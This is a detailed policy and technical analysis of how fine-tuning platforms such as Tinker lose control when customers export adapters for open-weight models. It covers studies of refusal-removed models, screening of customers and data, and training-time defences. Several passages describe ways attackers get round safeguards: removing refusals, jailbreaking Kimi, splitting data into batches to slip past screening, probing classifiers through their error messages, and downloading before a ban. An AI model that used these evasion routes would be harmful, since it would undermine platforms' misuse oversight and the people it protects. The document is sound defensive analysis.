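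| Model and format | Minimum GPU memory | Suggested Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, BF16 | 2 TB | 8 B300 or 16 H200 |
| Inkling, 4-bit | 600 GB | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |
| Inkling-Small, BF16 | 600 GB | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |
| Inkling-Small, 4-bit | 180 GB | 1 B300 or 2 H200 |

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, which take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each. It uses only 41 billion of them for any one token but may use different ones for the next, so the engine normally keeps them all in memory. The minimum memory figures leave little to spare, because the 4-bit weights alone take up about 592 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4*, and the engine needs more memory for the conversation.

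Software is less of an obstacle. vLLM has supported Inkling with LoRA adapters since the model's release, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists three other engines that can run the model.

Few retailers own eight data-centre GPUs, but they can rent them, as Kaplan rented a server for his much smaller models. The rental company can shut the server down, but it doesn't normally read or filter the requests that the customer's program handles. The cost of the hardware will put off some people who have an Inkling adapter, but it is no higher for them than for anyone who downloads Inkling itself.

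## How export changes the threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can see and can change, and what the defender controls. Here the defender is the platform, and the attacker is a customer who wants a tuned model for something the platform forbids, such as writing malware, and may lie about that purpose. The retailer with the support tickets is not an attacker, but it benefits from many of the same controls because tuning may have weakened its model's refusals.

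### Controls that end at the download

Most of a platform's controls work because every request passes through its servers. A serving filter, for example, can block a request for malware. A system prompt, which is text the platform adds to each request, can keep the model to certain topics. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send in a given time, which slows down someone who keeps rewording a forbidden question until it works.

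After export, the customer runs the model on hardware they control, and their own program writes the whole request. The platform can no longer filter the text, add its system prompt, or count requests. The adapter file does not contact the platform either.

Logs help a platform detect misuse that no single request reveals. One question about a chemical is usually innocent, but a customer's questions over several weeks may form a suspicious pattern. For example, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude had been used "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. A platform can't do this for an exported model because it has no record of the requests. It also loses evidence that would have helped it improve the filters for everyone else.

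Under Tinker's service terms, Thinking Machines Lab may review customers' use of the service and the material they send through it, automatically or manually, but is not required to. A model running on the customer's own server sends no material through the service, so this monitoring does not cover it.

Suspending an account stops the customer from training, querying the hosted model and requesting files. Deleting the hosted copy makes the loss permanent for a customer who has no other copy. Neither affects copies stored elsewhere. The same is true when a host withdraws a model for everyone, as Tinker did with Llama. Doubleword, another host of open models, lists Inkling on its product page as shut down since 30 October 2026, but anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

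A platform can improve a hosted model after customers have started using it by replacing the weights or tightening the filter. Once a model has been exported, the platform can only publish a better version and ask customers to switch. The retailer might delay switching because a safer base model would need a new adapter, which the retailer would have to pay for and test.

Developers of open-weight models face the same difficulty. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to abandon its restrictions and produce dangerous information about weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back. Even if Moonshot had fixed the problem the next day, the copies people had already downloaded would not have changed.

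### The last chance to refuse

A platform can turn a customer away at sign-up, after screening the data, during training, or when the customer asks to download the adapter. It can no longer do so once the customer has a complete copy.

On Tinker, the best time to stop an export is when the user requests a download link. Because the link carries its own authorisation, suspending the account after Tinker has issued it may not stop the download. The company might also have to delete the file or cancel the link, and it would have to act quickly, because the 146-megabyte example adapter takes about 12 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. The link's expiry protects only against someone finding it later, for instance in an old email.

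A platform's last chance to inspect an adapter can come before training ends. Tinker customers can export a checkpoint from any step, so a platform that inspects only the finished adapter may do so after the customer has downloaded an earlier version. Inspection has to cover every checkpoint that a customer can download.

A contract may also entitle a customer who loses access to download the adapter file. Under Thinking Machines Lab's terms, either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, by written notice. The company will then make reasonable efforts to keep the customer's data and any eligible weights available for download for 30 days, after which it may delete them.

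If the company ends a customer's agreement for a breach, including a breach of its acceptable use policy, it does not have to give the customer this 30-day period. Without that exception, a customer banned for training a malware model would have a month to download it.

Suspension is faster than termination. The terms let the company suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use:

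- poses a security risk to the service or anyone else;
- could harm its systems or other customers;
- could expose someone to legal liability;
- breaks the acceptable use policy, the data agreement or the law; or
- could be fraudulent.

The terms provide no download period for suspended customers, so if the company suspects misuse, the safest course is to suspend the account, investigate, and then terminate for breach if the suspicion holds up. If it instead ended the agreement without giving a reason, perhaps to avoid an argument, the suspected attacker would have 30 days to download the adapter under a literal reading of the terms. The company can usually terminate for breach instead, because it has sole discretion to decide what violates the policy.

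These provisions work only against a customer who has not yet downloaded the adapter. An attacker who has read the terms would download it as soon as it was good enough.

### What an attacker can do under each arrangement

Section 1 described four ways to obtain a tuned model. An attacker gains different powers from each.

| Attacker's power | Closed model tuned through an API | Open model kept on the platform | Open model exported | Open model tuned on own machines |
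|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the training data | Yes, subject to the vendor's checks | Yes, subject to the platform's checks | Subject to checks before download; freely afterwards | Yes |
| Choose the loss | Within the vendor's options | On some platforms, including Tinker and Snowflake | On some platforms before download; freely afterwards | Yes |
| Read the weights | No | The public base model only | Yes | Yes |
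| Train further | Through the vendor | Through the platform | Yes | Yes |
| Run unfiltered | Only if the vendor uses no filter | Only if the platform uses no filter | Yes | Yes |
| Keep access after a ban | No | To the public base model only | Yes | Yes, since there is no platform to ban anyone |

After downloading the adapter, a customer can do anything with the model that someone who trained it on their own hardware could do. The information the platform collected about the customer and the data can help a later investigation, but it doesn't restrict how the customer uses the model.

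A ban is less final for a customer who fine-tunes an open model than for one who fine-tunes a closed model, because the customer with the open model can spend the time and money to repeat the training elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning as a stage before open weights

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), Thinking Machines Lab argues that services like Tinker can make releasing a new model safer. A developer can begin by letting a limited group send requests to the model, then open it to the public with monitoring, and perhaps eventually publish the weights. Hosted fine-tuning adds a stage between sending requests and holding the weights. It lets customers choose their own data, loss functions and training loops, and the company considers this control most of the benefit of openness.

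The company accepts that this allows worse misuse than access to an unmodified model. But it says the risk is lower than with published weights because "the provider can monitor usage, maintain guardrails, and revoke access".

Whoever hosts the model holds all three of those powers. If the base weights are closed and the adapter stays on the platform, the claim is sound, because a banned customer has neither the tuned model nor the means to make another. If the base model is public but the adapter stays hosted, the platform controls only that adapter. If the customer can export the adapter and run it on a public base model, the platform loses all three powers and the intermediate stage ends.

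Most of the models on Tinker's list come from other developers who had already published the weights, so tuning them on Tinker can't be a stage before the weights are released. Inkling 2 Small is the clearest example of such a stage, because Thinking Machines Lab planned to withhold both the model's weights and customers' checkpoints for about a week after opening it for tuning.

A week of closed access lets the company see what customers try to train and withhold suspicious adapters. It could plausibly expose crude misuse, but a patient attacker could wait until it ends. The case for a longer stage depends more on what defenders do with the time. Thinking Machines Lab points to the winners of a US government contest in automated cyber defence, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. It also suggests giving vetted safety researchers full access to the weights before the public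 gets them.

The company doesn't specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stop a release, but says it will publish a fuller framework. It does say that nobody can treat refusals as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model.

### Whether a public base model makes export harmless

One could argue that export adds convenience but very little danger, because the dangerous step for an open-weight model was publishing the base weights. Anyone who can run an exported adapter already has the base model and could have trained an adapter without the platform.

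The argument can be put more exactly. Let F be the set of all models that people could make by fine-tuning a given base model, and let c(m) be the amount of help that a model m would give an attacker. An exported model e is a member of F, so

c(e) ≤ the highest c(m) for any m in F.

If the most dangerous model that could be made from an open-weight base would be acceptable in public, no adapter for that base can be worse. Developers have tried to estimate how dangerous that model would be by attacking their own models before release. Their estimate is the score of the worst model they managed to make, which may be lower than the true maximum, so an exported adapter could in principle exceed it.

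#### The gpt-oss study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used its own training systems to simulate an attacker with good technical skills, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

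The researchers trained one version to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. For comparison, they used three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3.

The reference point was OpenAI's internal "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below this level.

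In biology, the worst-case model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

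The attack had even less effect in cybersecurity. The tuned model did not overtake o3, and none of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as time management and tool use, and further training on security tasks didn't fix these weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises at least once if it had 367 attempts at each. On a hosted service, hundreds of attempts at the same task could run into a rate limit and would leave a trace in the logs. With an exported model, they require only computing time. The researchers thought that a well-funded attacker searching code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

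OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released the weights.

#### How far to trust the result

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. However, they did not attack the rival open models in the same way, so the study underestimates what those models could do and overstates gpt-oss's advance over them.

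METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI says it adopted. METR had marked six of its recommendations as urgent and believes OpenAI carried out five of those and part of the sixth.

The unfinished item was a clear public criterion for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose them. Readers can compare gpt-oss with o3 but can't check how far either model is from the threshold for High.

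METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision "without external oversight". That is a little unfair to the reviewers, though none of them could have stopped the release.

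Özcan and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with models already on the market, which they call "a moving target". If five successive releases each score 3 points above the last, each increase looks small, but the fifth release scores 15 points above the starting baseline. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

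METR notes in a footnote that the reviewers were not asked to consider a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes the weights for others to build on. This may be the most important gap for exported adapters. An adapter is small and easy to share, so a skilled customer can do the difficult training and pass the result to people who could not have done it themselves. Sharing does not change the set F, but it gives more people access to its dangerous members.

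#### The Inkling study

In a simpler test, Thinking Machines Lab trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reported that these versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

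The company gives no scores for the altered models and doesn't identify the open models it compared them with. It describes removing refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model in the dangerous subjects, so the Inkling test is a weaker estimate of the worst case. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology gains to removing refusals and adding a web browser.

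Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, and one of them, FAR.AI, covered weapons and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines Lab says none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models. It doesn't say whether the testers had the versions without refusals.

Neither study can replace a test of newer models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Inkling 41 points on its general index in July 2026 and gpt-oss-120b 24. The best Chinese open models scored higher than Inkling. A reassuring result for gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence about the strongest base models that platforms now tune.

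For the models these studies cover, the reply about the public base model is fairly convincing on raw capability. It is stronger still for an attacker who only wants a model that doesn't refuse. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to remove their refusals. Some are bound to be duplicates or poor work, but an attacker who can download one doesn't need a platform.

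### What the platform still contributes

The reply's weakest assumption is that anyone with the base model could have done the training. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, infrastructure, data and money. A platform supplies the infrastructure and reduces the skill and money a customer needs. It doesn't supply the dangerous data or the knowledge to judge whether the model's answers are right, which may be harder to obtain in biology.

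How much this help is worth depends mainly on the size of the model. Take a job of 10 million tokens, which is about five passes over the retailer's 5,000 support tickets. At the prices Thinking Machines Lab listed in November 2026, the training would cost:

| Base model | Total parameters | Price per million training tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $4.40 |
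| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | $4.84 | $48.40 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $5.61 | $56.10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $320.00 |

For the small Qwen model, renting is cheaper. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that one graphics card rented at $1.30 an hour can process about 14 million training tokens per hour, so the job would cost about 93 cents. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out such cards, so the estimate may be too low, but that hardly matters at these prices. Together AI charges at least $4 for most jobs, and anyone with working code and a few dollars can tune a small model without a platform.

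Inkling is different because, by Thinking Machines Lab's figures, just running it at full precision takes 16 Nvidia H200 cards, normally two machines of eight. Wyse, a third-party price listing, gave Together AI's lowest rate for the older H100 as $3.49 per card per hour in April 2026. An H200 has more memory and is unlikely to cost less, so a rough minimum for the rental is

16 × $3.49 = $55.84 per hour.

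Renting the machines for one hour therefore costs about as much as the whole job on Tinker. The true rental cost is probably higher, because training needs more memory than running the model. Training on the compressed 4-bit version might halve that cost.

An expert could keep the rental to about an hour. Training an adapter takes roughly four arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so training on 10 million tokens would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Sixteen H200s running at a tenth of their top speed would need about 17 minutes. Downloading nearly two terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit connection would add 26 minutes.

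Most people would take much longer. They would have to split the model across two machines, connect them and recover from crashes, and a day of trial and error would cost about $1,340. Huynh notes that Tinker doesn't charge for idle time and concedes that it is the better choice for very large models that need several machines. A beginner can tune Inkling on Tinker for roughly what an expert would pay to rent the machines.

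Cost is a weak barrier. According to Huynh, new Tinker users received $150 in free credits in July 2026. At the November price, that would cover about 26 million training tokens on Inkling, more than twice what the job described here needs.

An attacker who exports an adapter still has to pay to run a large model. That might be worthwhile for someone who needs thousands of answers, but an attacker with a single question would probably look for a smaller model.

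Turning away a suspicious customer therefore hinders them more with some base models than with others. A customer who wants to fine-tune Qwen3-8B can rent one GPU and finish the same day. Fine-tuning Inkling requires 16 data-centre GPUs and someone who can run a training job across them, so the customer would have to find both or get an adapter from someone who has already trained one.

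## Screening customers and training data

If a platform refuses a fine-tuning job before training starts, there is no adapter for the customer to download. Refusal therefore works equally well whether or not the platform offers downloads. The platform can refuse a job because of who the customer is or what the training data contains.

### Checking the customer

At sign-up, a platform can ask for as little as an email address or as much as a company registration and an identity document. A payment card adds a name and billing address that a bank has probably checked, although this safeguard is weaker if customers can use free credits without adding a card. A real business, such as a retailer, would easily pass any of these checks. The checks do more to deter someone who wants to stay anonymous than someone with a stolen card or a genuine company.

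Vetting also covers the customer's purpose. If a customer wants to fine-tune a model on virology papers, the platform might ask which laboratory they work for and then contact it. These checks take staff time, so they make most sense for the largest models and the most sensitive subjects.

Sanctions screening compares the customer's name, owners and location with government lists of people, companies and countries that a firm may not serve. It fulfils a legal duty, but an attacker who isn't on a list will pass. With staged access, a platform admits a few customers first and watches how they use the service before admitting more.

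Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025 as a private beta, with a waitlist for researchers and developers and a contact form for organisations. Groups at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research were already using it. The launch announcement doesn't mention misuse or explain how the company would choose among applicants, but BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* described user approval as vetting that could help prevent abuse. The waitlist may have been meant as a safety measure, but the company had other reasons to limit numbers, since it was offering a free trial of expensive hardware.

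The waitlist for Tinker ended on 12 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab announced that "Everybody can use Tinker now" and did not mention any vetting. It also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model and the largest it had offered. Few people could tune such a model on their own machines, so turning customers away became more useful at the same time as the company opened sign-up to everyone.

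Tinker's terms now rely mainly on what customers state about themselves. Customers must give accurate account details and may not hide their identity or misrepresent whom they work for. They also may not buy, sell or transfer API keys, the codes that identify an account to the service, without the company's consent. (A vetted customer who sold a key would be letting in a stranger.) By accepting the terms, customers confirm that:

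- they are not on a restricted-party list, such as those of the US, the EU and the UK;
- no listed party controls them or owns half or more of them;
- they are not in a country under comprehensive sanctions; and
- they are not using Tinker for a purpose that trade controls prohibit.

Thinking Machines Lab doesn't describe checking these statements itself. It may still do so, since it collects IP addresses and can use them to estimate a customer's location. Its *Privacy Notice* (2026) mentions "eligibility and screening information" only for applicants for its research grants.

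### Checking the data

When the customer uploads a whole dataset, a platform can screen it in five steps:

1. The customer uploads the file.
2. A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, scores each example for several kinds of harm.
3. The platform compares the scores with a threshold and decides whether the dataset passes.
4. A member of staff looks at datasets that fail, if the platform has people for this.
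5. The platform accepts or rejects the job. In serious cases it can also ban the customer or report them to the authorities.

The third step is harder than it looks, because a dataset contains many examples. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000. The retailer's 5,000 tickets would produce about five false flags, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

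A platform has to accept some flagged examples, because rejecting every dataset that contains one would turn away almost every customer of this size. As a result, some harmful material gets through.

Microsoft has documented how it checks fine-tuning jobs on its Azure cloud, although the current process may differ. Azure screens the training data automatically while importing it. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job. If the data passes, Azure also tests the trained model before the customer can deploy it.

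OpenAI's check seems to work similarly. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a post on the company's forum, a customer quotes a message rejecting a training file for having "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies, which suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes another customer's job log. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, too quickly for staff to have read them, then trained the model for 47 minutes and began evaluating it against the usage policies.

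OpenAI's service won't be a point of comparison for much longer. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. Its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Some of them will presumably move to platforms that tune open models, where a customer who gets past the data check may be able to download the result.

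Thinking Machines Lab's terms for Tinker are much less specific. They give the company the right to review customers' training data as well as prompts and answers. They also list OpenAI's Moderation API, which classifies text by type of harm, among the subcontractors that handle customers' personal data. This suggests that Thinking Machines Lab automatically screens at least some of what customers send. The company doesn't specify whether this screening includes training data, what score counts as a violation or what happens after a flag. A platform has reason to keep its exact threshold private, but it can still publish the steps, as Microsoft does.

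### False alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if very few jobs are malicious. Suppose 100 of a platform's 100,000 jobs are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious jobs and 999 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless jobs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
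| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about one in twelve. In general, if p is the share of jobs that are malicious, t the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless jobs it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A catch rate of 90% may be optimistic. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. With its best-performing set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of malicious jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The next table applies those rates to the same 100,000 jobs and also varies the original assumptions one at a time.

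| Assumptions | Malicious jobs caught | Malicious jobs missed | Harmless jobs flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Catch rate of 56.2%, as the audit agent achieved | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5.3% |
| Only 0.01% of jobs malicious | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few attackers would. In the original example, catching every attacker would raise that share only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

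The platform then has to decide what to do with 1,089 flagged jobs. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, the work takes about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks for one full-time employee. A large company can afford that, but the reviewer will see eleven harmless jobs for every malicious one and may start to approve jobs too quickly.

A second automatic check could shorten the queue. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 81 malicious jobs and 10 harmless ones would remain in the queue. But real checks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both would probably flag a security company's collection of malware samples, and they might also flag a shop's tickets about kitchen knives and cut fingers.

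The other choice is to reject every flagged job automatically, which leaves customers to deal with false alarms. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, describes a job that failed because Azure found violence in the data. Ayala's organisation was training a classifier and considered the flagged examples essential. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the filters on its deployed models, but the check on training data still blocked the job. The customer on OpenAI's forum reported that OpenAI was blocking nearly all of their jobs, although it had accepted the same data before. These accounts are one-sided, and the companies may have had good reasons, but Ayala's problem is predictable because a model that has to recognise violent text needs examples of it.

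An error message that specifies the type of harm helps an honest customer fix the data, but it also shows an attacker what the classifier detected. If failed jobs are free, the attacker can keep trying. Platforms can limit this by counting each account's failed jobs and having a person review accounts with many failures.

### What data screening misses

Screening looks for harmful content, so it misses harmless data that weakens a model's refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect in models with safety training in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes new experiments. The audit agent in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* also had difficulty with cases where harmless data had subtly and unintentionally reduced safety. A platform has to test the trained model to find such damage.

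Researchers have also found that malicious customers can get training data past automatic screening. Better screening still helps somewhat, because it stops careless attackers and makes the others work harder. But Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks at another, which is a reason not to rely on screening alone.

Confidentiality limits how closely a platform can inspect training data. A retailer's support tickets, for example, may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and each human review exposes them to another person. Tinker's terms restrict access to confidential datasets to staff and contractors who need it. They also forbid customers from uploading legally protected health or financial information, but this offers no protection if a customer ignores the rule.

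Thinking Machines Lab also promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technology. Businesses have good reason to want that promise, but read literally, it would prevent the company from using the harmful datasets it catches to train a better misuse detector.

A customer-written training loop causes a different problem, because the platform never has to receive a finished dataset. If the retailer sent its 5,000 tickets in batches of 100, it could save and download an adapter after ten batches, when Tinker would have received only a fifth of the tickets.

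The platform can still run a classifier on each batch as it arrives. A batch may look harmless even when the full dataset would not, so the platform would also need to keep a running total of the classifier's results for each customer across runs, and stop training when the total passed a threshold.

Reinforcement learning makes a customer's purpose harder to detect because the customer can score the model's answers on their own computer. Tinker receives the answers and numbers based on the scores, but it doesn't need the scoring rule. For example, one developer might reward short jokes and another long ones, and both could send the same jokes with different numbers attached. A classifier that processes only the text couldn't distinguish the two submissions.

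Amazon's Bedrock customers upload the scoring function, so the platform could inspect it before training. Tinker would have to infer the scoring rule from the scores or look at how the model's answers changed during the run.

### Records of who trained what

After a customer exports an adapter, the platform can still have a record of the job. A useful record would include the account and payment details, the base model, the dates, the amount of data and each download. The platform might also keep the training data and the adapter. Thinking Machines Lab applies different retention rules to different records and gives no fixed number of years for any of them.

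| Record | How long the company may keep it |
|---|---|
| Training data, prompts and answers | As long as it needs them to provide the service or comply with the law |
| Technical data about use of the service, excluding customers' content | No stated limit |
| Audit logs of systems that process personal data | A "commercially reasonable period" |
| Names, email addresses and IP addresses | As long as "reasonably necessary", including to prevent harm or enforce contracts |

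Customers who leave can also instruct Thinking Machines Lab to delete the personal data in their content, unless the law requires the company to keep it. A few years after an export, the company could probably still identify the account that trained a model, but it might no longer have the data that would show what the training was for. A platform could instead keep a hash of each deleted dataset, a short code computed from the file. The hash wouldn't reveal the dataset's contents, but it would let the platform confirm later that another file was an exact copy.

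Records of who trained and exported each adapter also help honest customers. If a platform discovers that one of its preset training settings weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests, it can notify every customer who exported an adapter trained with that setting. Those customers could then test their models or add a filter. If a customer is malicious, the platform can refuse further jobs and look for other accounts that use the same payment card or IP address.

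A record can also help the authorities find the person who trained a model. Thinking Machines Lab's privacy notice allows the company to give personal information to government authorities to answer inquiries and to protect the safety of its business and users. Its terms are stricter about the confidential parts of a dataset. The company can disclose them when the law requires it, normally after notifying the customer, but the terms don't clearly allow it to give a suspicious dataset to the police on its own initiative. This could matter in an urgent case, because the name on an account is weak evidence without the data.

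All of these uses depend on the identity check at sign-up. If the customer used a throwaway email address and free credits, the record may not identify anyone.

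## Safety measures applied to the adapter before download

A fine-tuning job can pass every check on the customer and the data and still produce an adapter that weakens the model's refusals. Before offering the download, a platform can change how it trains the adapter, correct the finished adapter, or test it and withhold it if the results are poor.

A safer training method or a correction changes the adapter's weights, so unlike a serving filter, it still has an effect when the customer runs the adapter on its own server. That helps the retailer, which never wanted a less safe model and has no reason to undo the platform's work. A customer who wants to remove the refusals can train the adapter further or start again from the public base model.

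### Changing how the platform trains the adapter

In ordinary fine-tuning, a harmful example in a batch counts as much as any other. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for reducing the influence of harmful examples.

The first stage happens once, before any customer's data arrive. The platform trains the model to refuse about 5,000 harmful requests while also keeping this quantity small:

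S(θ) = H(θ) − min H(φ), over all φ close to θ

The model's loss on harmful answers is high when the model is unlikely to give them. If a small change in the weights can lower this loss only slightly, a harmful example in a customer's data produces a weak gradient, and the model learns little from it. The platform also simulates a step of harmful training and teaches the model to refuse even after that step.

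In the second stage, the platform trains on the customer's data but gives each example its own share of influence. It first compares the customer's answer with a stock refusal:

r = log( p(customer's answer) / p(stock refusal) )

share of example i = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ), summed over the batch

In a batch with three support tickets at r = 2 and one harmful example at r = −1, each ticket gets a share of about 33% and the harmful example gets 1.6%. Ordinary training would give all four examples 25% each. The platform recalculates r for every batch as the model changes.

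Because r measures the model's tendency to refuse, Antibody could make fine-tuning less effective for some legitimate customers. If a security company trains a model to recognise malware, the base model may tend to refuse some of the company's examples, and Antibody would then give those examples little influence on training.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, instead add a penalty based on the model's attention heads. For each token, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far. Many heads give a large share to a single token, usually the first one, even if it means very little. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The average attention that other tokens pay to it is the head's sink value, α. For each head h, Liu and colleagues calculate the "sink divergence":

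dₕ = αₕ(harmful answers) − αₕ(refusals)

The platform then trains the model to minimise

task loss + λ × (average of max(0, dₕ) over all heads)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step the platform needs a batch of the customer's data for the task loss and two batches of its own for the penalty, one pairing harmful requests with harmful answers and the other pairing them with refusals. A head with sink values of 0.6 on harmful answers and 0.5 on refusals adds 0.1 to the sum that the penalty averages. If the values are the other way round, it adds nothing.

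The explanation for why this works is less certain than the scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that heads with positive divergence contribute to harmful behaviour, because switching them off made a tuned model less harmful. But one sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake.

Both teams mixed harmful examples into ordinary training sets. These examples made up a fifth of the data for Antibody and a tenth for Surgery. The teams then used a classifier to measure the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The table compares ordinary training with each defence, on Llama-2-7B for Antibody and Llama 3 8B for Surgery.

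| Defence | Training task | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, with defence | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | Movie reviews | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Antibody | News topics | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Antibody | School mathematics | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Antibody | General instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
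| Surgery | Movie reviews | 34.2% | 9.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Surgery | News topics | 31.0% | 7.4% | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| Surgery | School mathematics | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |

The gains are large on narrow tasks, with little or no loss of accuracy, and they also appear on other models. When the task was mathematics, Antibody reduced harmful answers from 32.1% to 0.9% on Gemma-2-9B, and Surgery reduced them from 27.3% to 11.3% on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model either team tried.

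The row for general instructions is the most relevant to the retailer, because support tickets are more like conversation than like sorting film reviews. Antibody left almost a quarter of the answers harmful there, and the tuned model did its task slightly worse. An older method called Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on refusal examples, reduced harmful answers to 11.4%. Nguyen and colleagues ran this test only once, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

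Neither team offers much evidence about customers whose data are entirely harmless. When the teams trained on mathematics with no harmful examples, Antibody reduced harmful answers from 2.1% to 1.0%, and Surgery reduced them from 15.1% to 5.5%. Mathematics is a mild case, as Seth and colleagues' results also suggest.

Surgery adds only about three minutes to an 11-minute training run. Antibody lengthened each customer's job by 77%, from 0.26 to 0.46 hours, on top of nearly six hours for the first stage. Nguyen and colleagues call the extra time per job minimal in one place and a particular concern in another, but it would matter to a platform that competes on price.

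Both methods assume the provider controls the training, which is a bigger obstacle for some platforms. Together AI and Crusoe run the training loop, so they could add either method. Tinker and Snowflake let customers write the loop and choose the loss function, so if they changed the loss without telling customers, they would no longer be selling what those customers asked for. Liu and colleagues also assume that the model stays on the provider's servers. They trained all the weights in every experiment, so Surgery's effect on a LoRA adapter is unknown.

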